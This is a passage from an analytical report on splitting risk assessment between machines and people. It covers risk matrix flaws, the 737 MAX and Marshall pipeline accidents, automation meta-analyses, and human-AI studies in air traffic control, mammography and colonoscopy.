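Many assessors choose a rating from a scale without calculating a distance. In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, a study at a large European airline, ten accident investigators judged the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk for 12 real events. Their agreement was low to moderate. Because the raters were specialists and two of the three questions were about consequences, this is fairly direct evidence against the assumption that people judge consequences consistently. In another part of the study, the researchers used software to weight the judgement of 14 experienced pilots and concluded that they could rely on only four as experts.

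Some disagreement arises because a severity scale allows only one answer, even when an event could have very different outcomes. A gas leak, for example, might hurt nobody or kill 50 people. Two raters can make the same forecast and still give different ratings if one has the worst outcome in mind and the other the usual one. Talbot (2018) lists limits of risk matrices that the risk analyst Tony Cox identified, including that nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. The choice between the worst and the usual outcome partly reflects the rater's attitude to risk, so ratings include value judgements even when raters think they are only predicting.

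Untrained raters also do poorly. Ball and Watt showed students photographs of three public places where someone could fall to their death from an unprotected edge. The students had learned to use a risk matrix but not to judge likelihood or severity, and their scores were inaccurate and inconsistent. Carvalho and Melo note in *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment* that such scoring methods are popular with safety practitioners, although researchers haven't fully studied their reliability.

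Multiplying ratings makes small disagreements larger. Suppose one member of an FMEA team scores a failure 7 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 6 for detection, and another scores it one point higher on each. Their risk priority numbers are 210 and 336. The second is 60% higher, which could move the failure a long way up the list.

### How a risk matrix can reverse a ranking

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The assessor picks a row and a column, and the colour of the cell gives the priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox proved that such a grid can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating, even if the assessor places both correctly.

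For example, a risk matrix might rate four faults at a pumping station. Likelihood is high above 50% a year, and cost is high above $50,000. The matrix rates a fault as high if both are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

| Fault | Chance in a year | Cost | Expected cost | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn seal | 65% | $10,000 | $6,500 | Medium |
| Sticking valve | 40% | $35,000 | $14,000 | Low |
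| Corroded fitting | 35% | $40,000 | $14,000 | Low |
| Failing motor | 10% | $65,000 | $6,500 | Medium |

The matrix places both of the $6,500 faults above both of the $14,000 faults. Someone who ranked these pairs by tossing a coin would be right half the time on average, while the matrix is wrong every time. (Expected cost is a fair standard here as long as none of the losses is large enough to threaten the company.)

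The reversal happens because one extreme value is enough for a fault to be rated medium, whereas expected cost is highest when both values are fairly large. In this example the more likely faults cost less, so probability and impact are negatively correlated. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that ranking errors are possible even when the two are unrelated, and that with a negative correlation like this one a random ranking can be better than the matrix. Cox thought negative correlation might be common in practice. Cox also says, in a passage quoted by the software company Wolters Kluwer, that matrices can be very useful when the correlation is positive, because the most likely hazards are then also the worst.

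A matrix can also give very different risks the same rating. A 1% chance of losing $1,000 and a 49% chance of losing $49,000 are both rated low here, although the expected loss from the second is about 2,400 times as high. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

Adding cells to the grid helps a little. A four-by-four grid that multiplied its row and column numbers would correctly put the valve and the fitting first. But it would still rate a 51% chance of losing $26,000 above a 49% chance of losing $49,000, even though the second has the larger expected loss.

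Organisations also disagree about which colour to give a risk score. In one survey, 99 hospitals that scored risks from 1 to 25 had, between them, 28 different ways of assigning the scores to coloured bands.

These errors matter for the proposed split because a matrix is an obvious place to combine a machine's estimate of likelihood with a person's estimate of severity, and the ranking could be wrong even if both estimates are right. An assessor avoids this problem by recording the two numbers instead of the categories.

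### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes show how a forecast of consequences can fail when it depends on what people will do. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the airflow. A program called MCAS then pushed the nose down, and could do so again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

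Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might activate by mistake. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company rated this hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determines how strict the safety requirements are. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem, act immediately and follow a procedure they had memorised. Guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, allowed these assumptions.

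Boeing had pilots test the hazard in a simulator, but its engineers reproduced only the movement of the tail surface that MCAS controls. They didn't simulate the faulty sensor, which on the real flights also set off a vibrating control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to work out which problem to deal with first. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew didn't fully counter the last few.

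Boeing had found the hazard but was wrong about how readily a crew would deal with it. The failure was in consequence prediction, specifically in judging what carmakers call controllability, on which language models also did worst. The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. The FAA and industry had warned in a joint 2002 study that no methods existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

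Human judgement also saved the Lion Air plane on its previous flight, when a different crew faced the same fault. The captain switched off the automatic and electric control of the tail surface, then switched it back on. When the problem returned, the captain switched the control off again, and the crew finished the flight using manual trim.

Three crews responded in three ways, and we can't tell from this case how often Boeing's assumptions hold. The company used those assumptions for flight controls on all its models. Successful recoveries are also less likely to be investigated than crashes, and the earlier Lion Air flight might have attracted little attention if the aircraft hadn't crashed on its next flight. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, the board's chairman said its report does not analyse the accident pilots' actions, so the report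 doesn't establish how much the extra alerts contributed. Judgement was not the only problem at Boeing. Kroll and colleagues say that business pressure led the company to suppress many safety activities around the new system, and a better forecaster might have faced the same pressure.

### The Marshall pipeline rupture

On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge broke open in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan, during a planned shutdown. Machines gave correct warnings, but people explained them away. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) describes the 17 hours that passed before control room staff realised the pipeline had broken.

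Several alarms appeared within five minutes, including one from a system that compares the amount of oil entering the pipe with the amount leaving it. The analyst responsible for that system blamed column separation, a bubble of vapour in a pipe that isn't completely full. The alarm cleared soon afterwards, as such alarms do when the flow stops, and the operators stopped worrying.

The next morning the staff restarted the line and received more leak alarms. Enbridge's procedure required them to shut down if they couldn't clear a column separation within ten minutes, but a shift leader used a draft procedure that allowed more time, and they pumped for about an hour. Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, yet only 71,062 gallons had reached the terminal at the far end. The analyst called the alarm "false", a supervisor approved another attempt, and they pumped for another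 half hour. These two restarts released 81% of the roughly 843,000 gallons that escaped. About 320 people reported symptoms, nobody died, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time of the report.

Detection worked, but the staff failed at estimating likelihood, the step that the proposed split would give to a machine. Their explanation had some basis. They had often seen column separation set off alarms at startup and shutdown, and few of them had ever experienced a rupture. A station upstream was also closed for an inspection, which they thought would make the restart difficult. They were treating the alarm as one of Meehl's broken-leg cases, where a special fact overrides the formula. But the land around Marshall is fairly flat, which makes column separation less likely, and leak alarms on this line were rare. Nobody checked either fact before attributing the alarm to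 column separation.

The staff also debated whether the alarm was true or false, when even a small probability of a leak was enough reason to wait. Suppose that keeping the line shut for an inspection would have cost $1 million, and that the restarts caused half of the clean-up bill. Waiting would then have been worthwhile if the probability of a leak was above about 0.3%. A shift leader asked a regional manager that morning whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. The manager thought not, adding "We haven't had any phone calls", and was willing to let the control room start the line a third time. Residents had been reporting the smell since the previous evening, but to the emergency services rather than to Enbridge. When a gas company worker finally rang Enbridge about the oil, the control room closed the valves within about a minute.

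The National Energy Board, Canada's pipeline regulator at the time, also found that Enbridge had misread the alarms and departed from approved procedures. Those procedures required staff to shut down the pipeline if they couldn't rule out a leak within ten minutes, so they already included a judgement about consequences. Software that enforced the limit would have prevented most of the pumping.

People had also overridden a correct detection years earlier. In 2005 an ultrasonic tool inside the pipe found the crack that later burst. A junior analyst at the inspection company labelled it a field of small cracks, and a supervisor changed the label to a single crack-like defect. According to the NTSB, Enbridge would probably have dug up the pipe under the original label. Enbridge's engineers then calculated that the crack did not need to be dug up. They ignored the tool's margin of error, assumed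 a wall 0.285 inches thick when the nominal thickness was 0.25, and used a smaller safety margin for cracks than for corrosion. The NTSB repeated the calculation and found that changing any one of these choices put the crack on the list for excavation.

One rupture can't show how often controllers are right to dismiss an alarm. Even if they had correctly attributed hundreds of other alarms to vapour bubbles, the accident report would not include them. The analyst also had some reason to distrust the software, which nobody had adjusted for the closed station. And the staff worked as a badly organised team in which supervisors deferred to the analyst, so the case is weaker evidence of what a single well-trained controller would have done.

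### What experts know that the data lack

The ASSURANCE recalculation comes closest to measuring the value of local knowledge. When the teams received a few facts that the plant's staff could have told them, a 20,000-fold disagreement about one pipe almost disappeared. But pipe lengths and operating hours are easy to store in a database, and a machine could use them as well as an engineer can. The result therefore shows that assessors need facts about the site, but not that they need a person's judgement once they have those facts.

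The stronger case for experts is that they know things nobody has recorded. The team that considered trucks moving while connected included three causes for which it had no failure data. Its numbers may have been poor, but an analyst who relied only on the databases would have left those causes out. ASSURANCE can't show how well people spot truly new hazards, because it compared the seven teams only with one another and so couldn't have revealed a hazard they all missed.

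At Marshall, several people suspected a leak. During the first restart, the operator told a colleague that either the line had drained or it was leaking, and after the second restart said, "Something about this feels wrong." The operator at the receiving terminal raised the possibility of a leak, but the analyst dismissed it. On the next shift, another operator looked back through the records, saw the large drop in pressure at the time of the rupture and told the shift leader.

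Kroll and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew a rubber seal could fail, but the organisation didn't bring that knowledge together or act on it. Kroll and colleagues argue that this is common and that the hazards behind many disasters were well known beforehand. If so, a company that relies on its experts' judgement also needs a way for a junior analyst or a terminal operator to stop the work.

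## Experiments with people using automated aids

In experiments, researchers can measure how often people misuse a correct warning by giving them an automated aid, taking it away or making it fail, and counting the mistakes. Accident reports such as the one on Marshall can't show how often this happens.

### Eighteen experiments on how much to automate

Much of this research compares degrees of automation, the measure that combines stage and level. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, including three of the meta-analysis's four authors, later summarised its findings in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They describe a trade-off in which more automation helps while it works and does more harm when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

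Few of the experiments had reported the size of their effects, so the analysts worked with rankings. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with work done entirely by hand at zero. They then ranked the same conditions by how well people performed, and treated two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse:

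τ = (C − D) / √(n × m)

C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite orders. The number of pairs not tied on automation is n, and the number not tied on performance is m. Suppose an operator tries three leak aids. The first displays readings, the second adds the probability of a leak, and the third also recommends whether to shut down. The first two tie on performance, and the operator does significantly better with the third. Then C is 2, D is 0, n is 3 and m is 2, so tau is 0.82.

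The averages across experiments were:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

The routine benefit is well supported, but the evidence of harm is weaker. The p-values for failure and situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing and what it will probably do next) come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Ordinary two-tailed tests would double them to about 0.06 and 0.10, both above the usual limit of 0.05.

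Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. An aid that slows people by two seconds after a failure and one that makes them miss a leak could both score −1. Small experiments often fail to reach significance, so counting their differences as ties may have hidden some real effects.

"Failure" in the table means a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task by hand. A leak detector can also err without breaking down, by missing a leak or raising a false alarm. The meta-analysis grouped the mistakes that automation bias causes in such cases with questionnaires and other measures of situation awareness, so it gives no separate figure for them.

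### The step from analysis to choice

Six of the experiments compared a machine that only gathered or analysed information with one that also selected an action. The benefit and the harm were both greater in these experiments, with a tau of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The analysts' explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation, so they cope better if they have to take over. They recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a sudden return to manual work would be a serious problem.

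This is the main experimental argument for stopping automation before the decision, but like the four-stage model, it gives no reason why only people should predict consequences.

The −0.90 is also less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with taus of −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both, with students as participants, and two of the three also co-wrote the meta-analysis.

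Even if the boundary is real, it doesn't follow that a machine should never choose. Let g be what a company gains each time an automated decision works, L the extra loss when the automation fails, and f the probability of failure. Automating the decision pays if

f < g / (g + L)

If automatic shutdown saved $1,000 each time it worked and cost an extra $500,000 each time it failed, it would be worthwhile as long as it failed less than about once in 500 uses. Slides from the National Academies describe the same kind of trade-off as "no free lunch", because supporting diagnosis instead of decisions reduces the losses from failures but also the benefits.

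### Machines that detect and people who decide

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested an arrangement close to the proposed split. Twelve pilots in a flight simulator had to stay on a set path, correct abnormal lights and gauges, and deal with targets on the ground. In some trials, they did all of this by hand. With partial automation, the computer found and identified each target and selected a weapon, and the pilot checked its choice and fired. With full automation, the computer also fired.

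The pilots kept to the path better with either form of automation than without it. They corrected the lights and gauges faster with partial automation than with full automation, although Hancock had expected full automation to leave them more attention for their other tasks. Hancock concluded that pilots should keep control of the final release.

Hancock's instructions weaken that conclusion. Before the fully automated trial, Hancock told the pilots that they would have to report how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed, and keeping count may have slowed their responses to the gauges. The targets were cubes, spheres and pyramids, so firing required checking the computer's work but not judging what destroying the target would mean.

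An air traffic control experiment published in 2025 shows what can go wrong with this arrangement. Its 192 participants watched simulated traffic for conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to come too close to each other. Software highlighted conflicts and near misses for one group, who resolved the conflicts themselves. It resolved the conflicts for a second group and did both for a third. The automation failed once for each participant.

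Highlighting helped when it worked. When only the automatic resolution failed, people who also had highlighting noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had automatic resolution alone, and the share who missed it was 8 percentage points lower. But when the highlighting failed, the share who missed the failure was 42 points higher among people who relied on highlighting and made the decisions themselves than among those with automatic resolution alone. When both aids failed together, the share was 15 points higher.

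The group that did worst worked under almost exactly the proposed division of labour. They had kept the decision, but when the software missed a conflict, nothing alerted them that a decision was needed. Leaving the choice to a person can protect against a bad recommendation but does little about a missed hazard, which needs a second means of detection that doesn't depend on the first. At Marshall, the residents who smelled oil could have provided one if their reports had reached the control room.

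### Licensed operators in nuclear simulators

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the other four separately in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. More automation improved routine performance for airline pilots, worsened it for military personnel planning drone routes, and made no difference in the other two. None of the three experiments that measured situation awareness found that it fell.

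They also had evidence from full-scale simulators of nuclear control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe four experiments:

- In 1998, researchers tried to measure the degree of automation in six realistic scenarios from records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done. Different calculations gave such different answers that almost any classification was possible.
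- In the first of two 2002 experiments, computerised procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on workload, awareness or the handling of failures.
- In the second 2002 experiment, situation awareness rose as the procedures became more automated.
- In 2009, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers looked for cases where operators had lost track of the plant and did not find the expected drop in performance.

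The first 2002 experiment is weaker than it seems. A summary table in the slides describes its participants as licensed operators, but according to another slide, most were engineers. They also worked alone instead of in crews and didn't have to use the computerised procedures.

The main published test is *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), also by Jamieson and Skraaning. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with different degrees of automation. As automation increased, the crews' awareness rose, they handled failures no worse, and they did not report the expected change in workload.

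Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect properly. Their most important objection was that the software guiding the crews through the procedure kept working. The failure was a valve in the plant that stuck open, and an aid for managing faults could well help with that. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. With eight crews in each condition, it might have missed a real effect.

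Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of awareness. Operators had to say which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since operators reported more trouble staying in touch with the process as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed these ratings too readily.

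In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and still concluded that designers of complex systems lack evidence for the effect. Their later paper, *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), uses three aviation incidents to argue that researchers have often defined automation failure too narrowly. The definition matters in cases like the 737 MAX, where MCAS worked as Boeing had programmed it but a faulty sensor gave it the wrong information. An experiment that only switches an aid off doesn't test how people cope with an aid that works as designed but receives bad data.

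A sample of eight crews is too small to rule out a moderate loss of performance, and an experiment in which the aid never failed is weak evidence about aids that do. But the opposing view also lacks strong evidence from professionals. Control room designers can treat the boundary between analysis and choice as a sensible precaution to test in their own simulator rather than as an established law.

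### Whether a person and an AI beat the better of the two

Most of the experiments in this debate used conventional automation, but *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments with AI systems, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from classifying images to writing text, and the participants included doctors, students and paid online workers.

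Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. They made two comparisons:

| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

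AI therefore helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. The figure for how much AI helped may be too high, because the analysis found signs that journals favour studies in which AI improves people's performance. The analysis found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54), which was the case for about two-thirds of the effect sizes.

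The difference shows in two tasks that one research team tested with the same experimental design. The AI was right 73% of the time on both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the AI would be wrong only when both were wrong. If the two made their mistakes independently, that would mean 95% accuracy on the birds and 88% on the hotel reviews. People using the AI came close to this on the birds, but on the reviews they would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

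In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results are therefore mostly about people reviewing a machine's answer, and they suggest that this review helps only when the reviewer knows more than the machine. Being an expert was not enough, since experts and non-experts had the same average loss. These results fit Meehl's evidence that people should rarely override a good formula. They also mean that a human check can lose its value as AI improves, although the average result rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023, and the 2023 figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

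Most of these experiments measured accuracy, which counts all mistakes equally. Suppose an AI makes 27 mistakes in 100 cases, missing 2 leaks and causing 25 needless shutdowns, while a person working with it makes 31, missing 1 leak and causing 30 needless shutdowns. If a missed leak costs 200 times as much as a needless shutdown, the pair's mistakes cost as much as 230 shutdowns, compared with 425 for the AI alone, even though the pair is less accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that keeping people involved can be right when they prevent rare but very costly errors, and call for measures that account for costs.

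Human-AI combinations showed a loss on decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number (g = −0.27), but not on open-ended tasks such as writing (g = 0.19, not clearly different from zero). Responding to a warning usually requires a decision, but drafting a hazard analysis is closer to writing, so the average loss may not apply to it.

### Three experiments that divided the work in advance

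In nearly all of the 106 experiments, the person and the AI both did the whole task. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three in which the researchers had assigned each a separate part beforehand. The combined effect size for these three was g = 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
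|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing rehabilitation patients | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Classifying images | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Summarising posts (score out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

In the first experiment, physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave the AI feedback on the features it used. This feedback improved the inputs, but the AI still made the assessment, much as with Meehl's formulas.

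In the second, the AI learned to predict both its own confidence about each image and a person's. It classified the images on which it predicted its confidence would be higher than the person's and passed the rest to a person. This divides the work by case instead of by step, much as Agrawal and colleagues suggested dividing it by how familiar a situation is.

In the third, the AI drafted a summary and a person edited it. The result was slightly worse than what people wrote unaided. Siddique's model predicts a similar loss when engineers review an AI's draft of a hazard analysis, though editing a summary is much easier than finding missing hazards.

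The two successes are encouraging because the AI outperformed people in both, and in such cases the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. The experiments show that dividing work in advance can succeed, but none of the three tested the division proposed for risk assessment, in which a machine detects a hazard and a person judges its consequences.

### Feedback, explanations and practice

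People may do badly with AI in experiments because they have no chance to learn when to trust it. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had used. Participants in the typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 studies told participants the correct answer after each case.

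Berger and colleagues compared studies with and without this feedback, using the same measure of whether the combination beat the better party:

| Studies | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Those in which the AI explained its answers | 0.30 | −0.31 |

The overall difference is tentative because its interval just includes zero. The evidence is stronger for studies with explanations, where the data were about 21 times as likely if feedback mattered as if it didn't. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, but people who keep finding out the right answer can learn which explanations to distrust.

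None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. The result for feedback with explanations also comes from only 24 effect sizes. The pattern still held when Berger and colleagues accounted for the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined. In three studies with detailed records, people followed a better AI more closely over time if they had useful signs of its reliability.

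Feedback about rare hazards is much harder to get. On the pipeline described earlier, about 1 alarm in 100 is real. An operator who investigated 30 alarms, the number of cases in a typical experiment, would have only about a one-in-four chance of seeing a real leak. The operator might learn to distrust the detector, even though its alarms are worth acting on at that rate. No ordinary amount of practice would show anyone a leak that the detector missed, which happens once in a million checks. A simulator could present both detected and missed leaks, which is another reason for the practice that Bainbridge recommended.

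Such training could also include failures of the aid itself. Earlier research had found that experiencing an automation failure beforehand changes how people use an aid, but none of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis had trained people this way.

Explanations seem to add little to the benefit of AI advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. People who received AI advice with an explanation did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people who received the advice without one. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small benefit may be overstated. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it showed which inputs had mattered, described what would have changed the answer, or gave similar examples.

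Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant benefit from explanations or from telling people how confident the AI was. The finding about confidence is a problem for the proposed split because it suggests that people shown a probability may not compare it with a threshold. A company could have the software make that comparison and ask a person to look for facts the software lacks.

### Assistants that do every stage at once

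Many people now get warnings from general-purpose AI assistants. Someone who tells a chatbot they smell gas may receive an opinion on whether there is a leak, an account of what could happen and advice on what to do, all in one answer. The proposed split does not obviously apply here unless the person chooses to think before following the advice.

*GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026), a commentary, argues that generative AI automates all four stages together, and that nobody knows whether the lumberjack effect holds for the nearly one billion people who use it. The commentary describes the older evidence as coming from trained operators in narrow fields, but most participants in the 2014 meta-analysis were students who had practised a laboratory task, so they may have been more like the public than like nuclear operators. Still, they had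 some practice at a single task with a known right answer, whereas a person asking a chatbot about a gas leak has probably never dealt with one and may not find out afterwards whether the advice was good.

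## Detection systems in use: cancer screening, sepsis alerts, hurricane warnings and software flaws

Hospitals, weather forecasters and computer security teams already share risk assessment with machines, and some of them have kept count of the results. They divide the work in different ways:

| | Who detects | Who estimates likelihood | Who judges consequences | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
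| Breast screening | AI and radiologists | AI, then radiologists | Mostly doctors at a later stage | Radiologists |
| Sepsis alerts | Software and clinicians | Software, then clinicians | Clinicians | Clinicians |
| Hurricanes | Forecasters, using satellites and aircraft | AI and physics models, then forecasters | Flood models, forecasters and local officials | Forecasters for warnings, officials for evacuations |
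| Software flaws | Researchers and AI tools | A statistical model | The organisation that uses the software | The same organisation |

Only the last row comes close to the proposed split.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The MASAI trial in south-west Sweden tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need a second reader. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women, screened between April 2021 and December 2022, to the usual double reading or to reading with AI.

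*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which a program called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored below 10, and two read each scan that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. The program also marked suspicious spots on the riskier scans, but the radiologists were told to read the whole scan before turning the marks on. They were also told to recall a woman for more tests if her scan was in the top 1% for risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

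| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among the recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers than those who didn't, and did 44% fewer readings. They recalled 83 more women, finding 76 more cancers with only seven more false alarms.

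*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, shown in the last row. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, so they include the ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers set out to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded, because the top of the 95% interval is an 18% increase. The result doesn't establish that AI lowered the rate. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction in diagnoses in the following years, but a difference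 of 11 cancers could easily be chance.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, was clearly higher with AI, at 80.5% (338 of 420) compared with 73.8% (262 of 355) without it. But most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and little from the 11 fewer found afterwards. If all 76 would otherwise have come to light within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. Even the most favourable end of the confidence interval, 0.65, means only about 33 fewer. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have appeared after two years, or never.

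Finding a slow-growing cancer early can save a life, but it can also lead to needless surgery if the cancer would never have caused harm, a problem doctors call overdiagnosis. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and the two groups had equal numbers of the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers, from 67 to 100, was in the least aggressive grade. As Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, which are both needed to weigh lives saved against needless operations.

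### What the radiologists decided

The AI placed 655 scans in its highest-risk group, and the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of those women, about 255. Hernström and colleagues take this as a sign that the radiologists' final decision is important. Recalling the other 400 women could have raised the number of false alarms by up to half. But Hernström and colleagues don't say how many of those 400 turned out to have cancer, and no group in the trial left the decision to the AI. The trial supports the arrangement as a whole but doesn't show how much the final human decision contributed.

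A radiologist who dismisses a high-risk scan is judging whether a spot is cancer, as the AI has just done. The consequences of a particular cancer play little part in that judgement until a biopsy shows what kind it is. MASAI is therefore good evidence for having people and AI both do detection, but provides little evidence on whether AI should do detection while people judge consequences. The radiologists did have some information that the AI lacked, and recalled 169 women in the AI group because of symptoms the women had reported.

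Hernström and colleagues showed the radiologists the risk scores to bias them. Knowing that cancer is rare among low-scoring scans and common among high-scoring ones should help radiologists raise fewer false alarms in the first group and miss fewer cancers in the second. The same kind of influence leads people into error in laboratory studies of automation bias. The designers tried to use it, and limited the danger by hiding the marks until the end of each reading.

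How radiologists work with the AI may matter as much as the software. In two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, a single radiologist read each scan alongside AI, which sent suspicious scans to a group of radiologists for discussion. This raised detection by only 4% to 5% over double reading, though different software could explain some of the gap with MASAI. In MASAI, the advantage of AI seemed to grow from 20% in the first 80,000 women to 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists came to trust the AI as they learned what happened to the women they recalled. This would fit the finding that feedback helps people work with AI, but an increase of that size could also be due to chance.

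The trial used one AI program and one make of X-ray machine, in a region where radiologists recall few women to begin with. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already started adopting the method.

### Colonoscopy when the AI is switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and removes them. AI software can analyse the video and mark possible growths. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

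AI raises this rate in most trials. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. The gain in ordinary use may be smaller. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. The rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Half of the doctors who answered a survey there thought the AI marked too many harmless spots. Zhou's own hospital tried a similar device for three months, saw no benefit and stopped using it.

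Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors who had become used to AI performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 for a trial in which it was used on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

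Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were paying less attention. Bainbridge warned of a similar loss of skill in plant operators. Three months is a very short time for this to happen to doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

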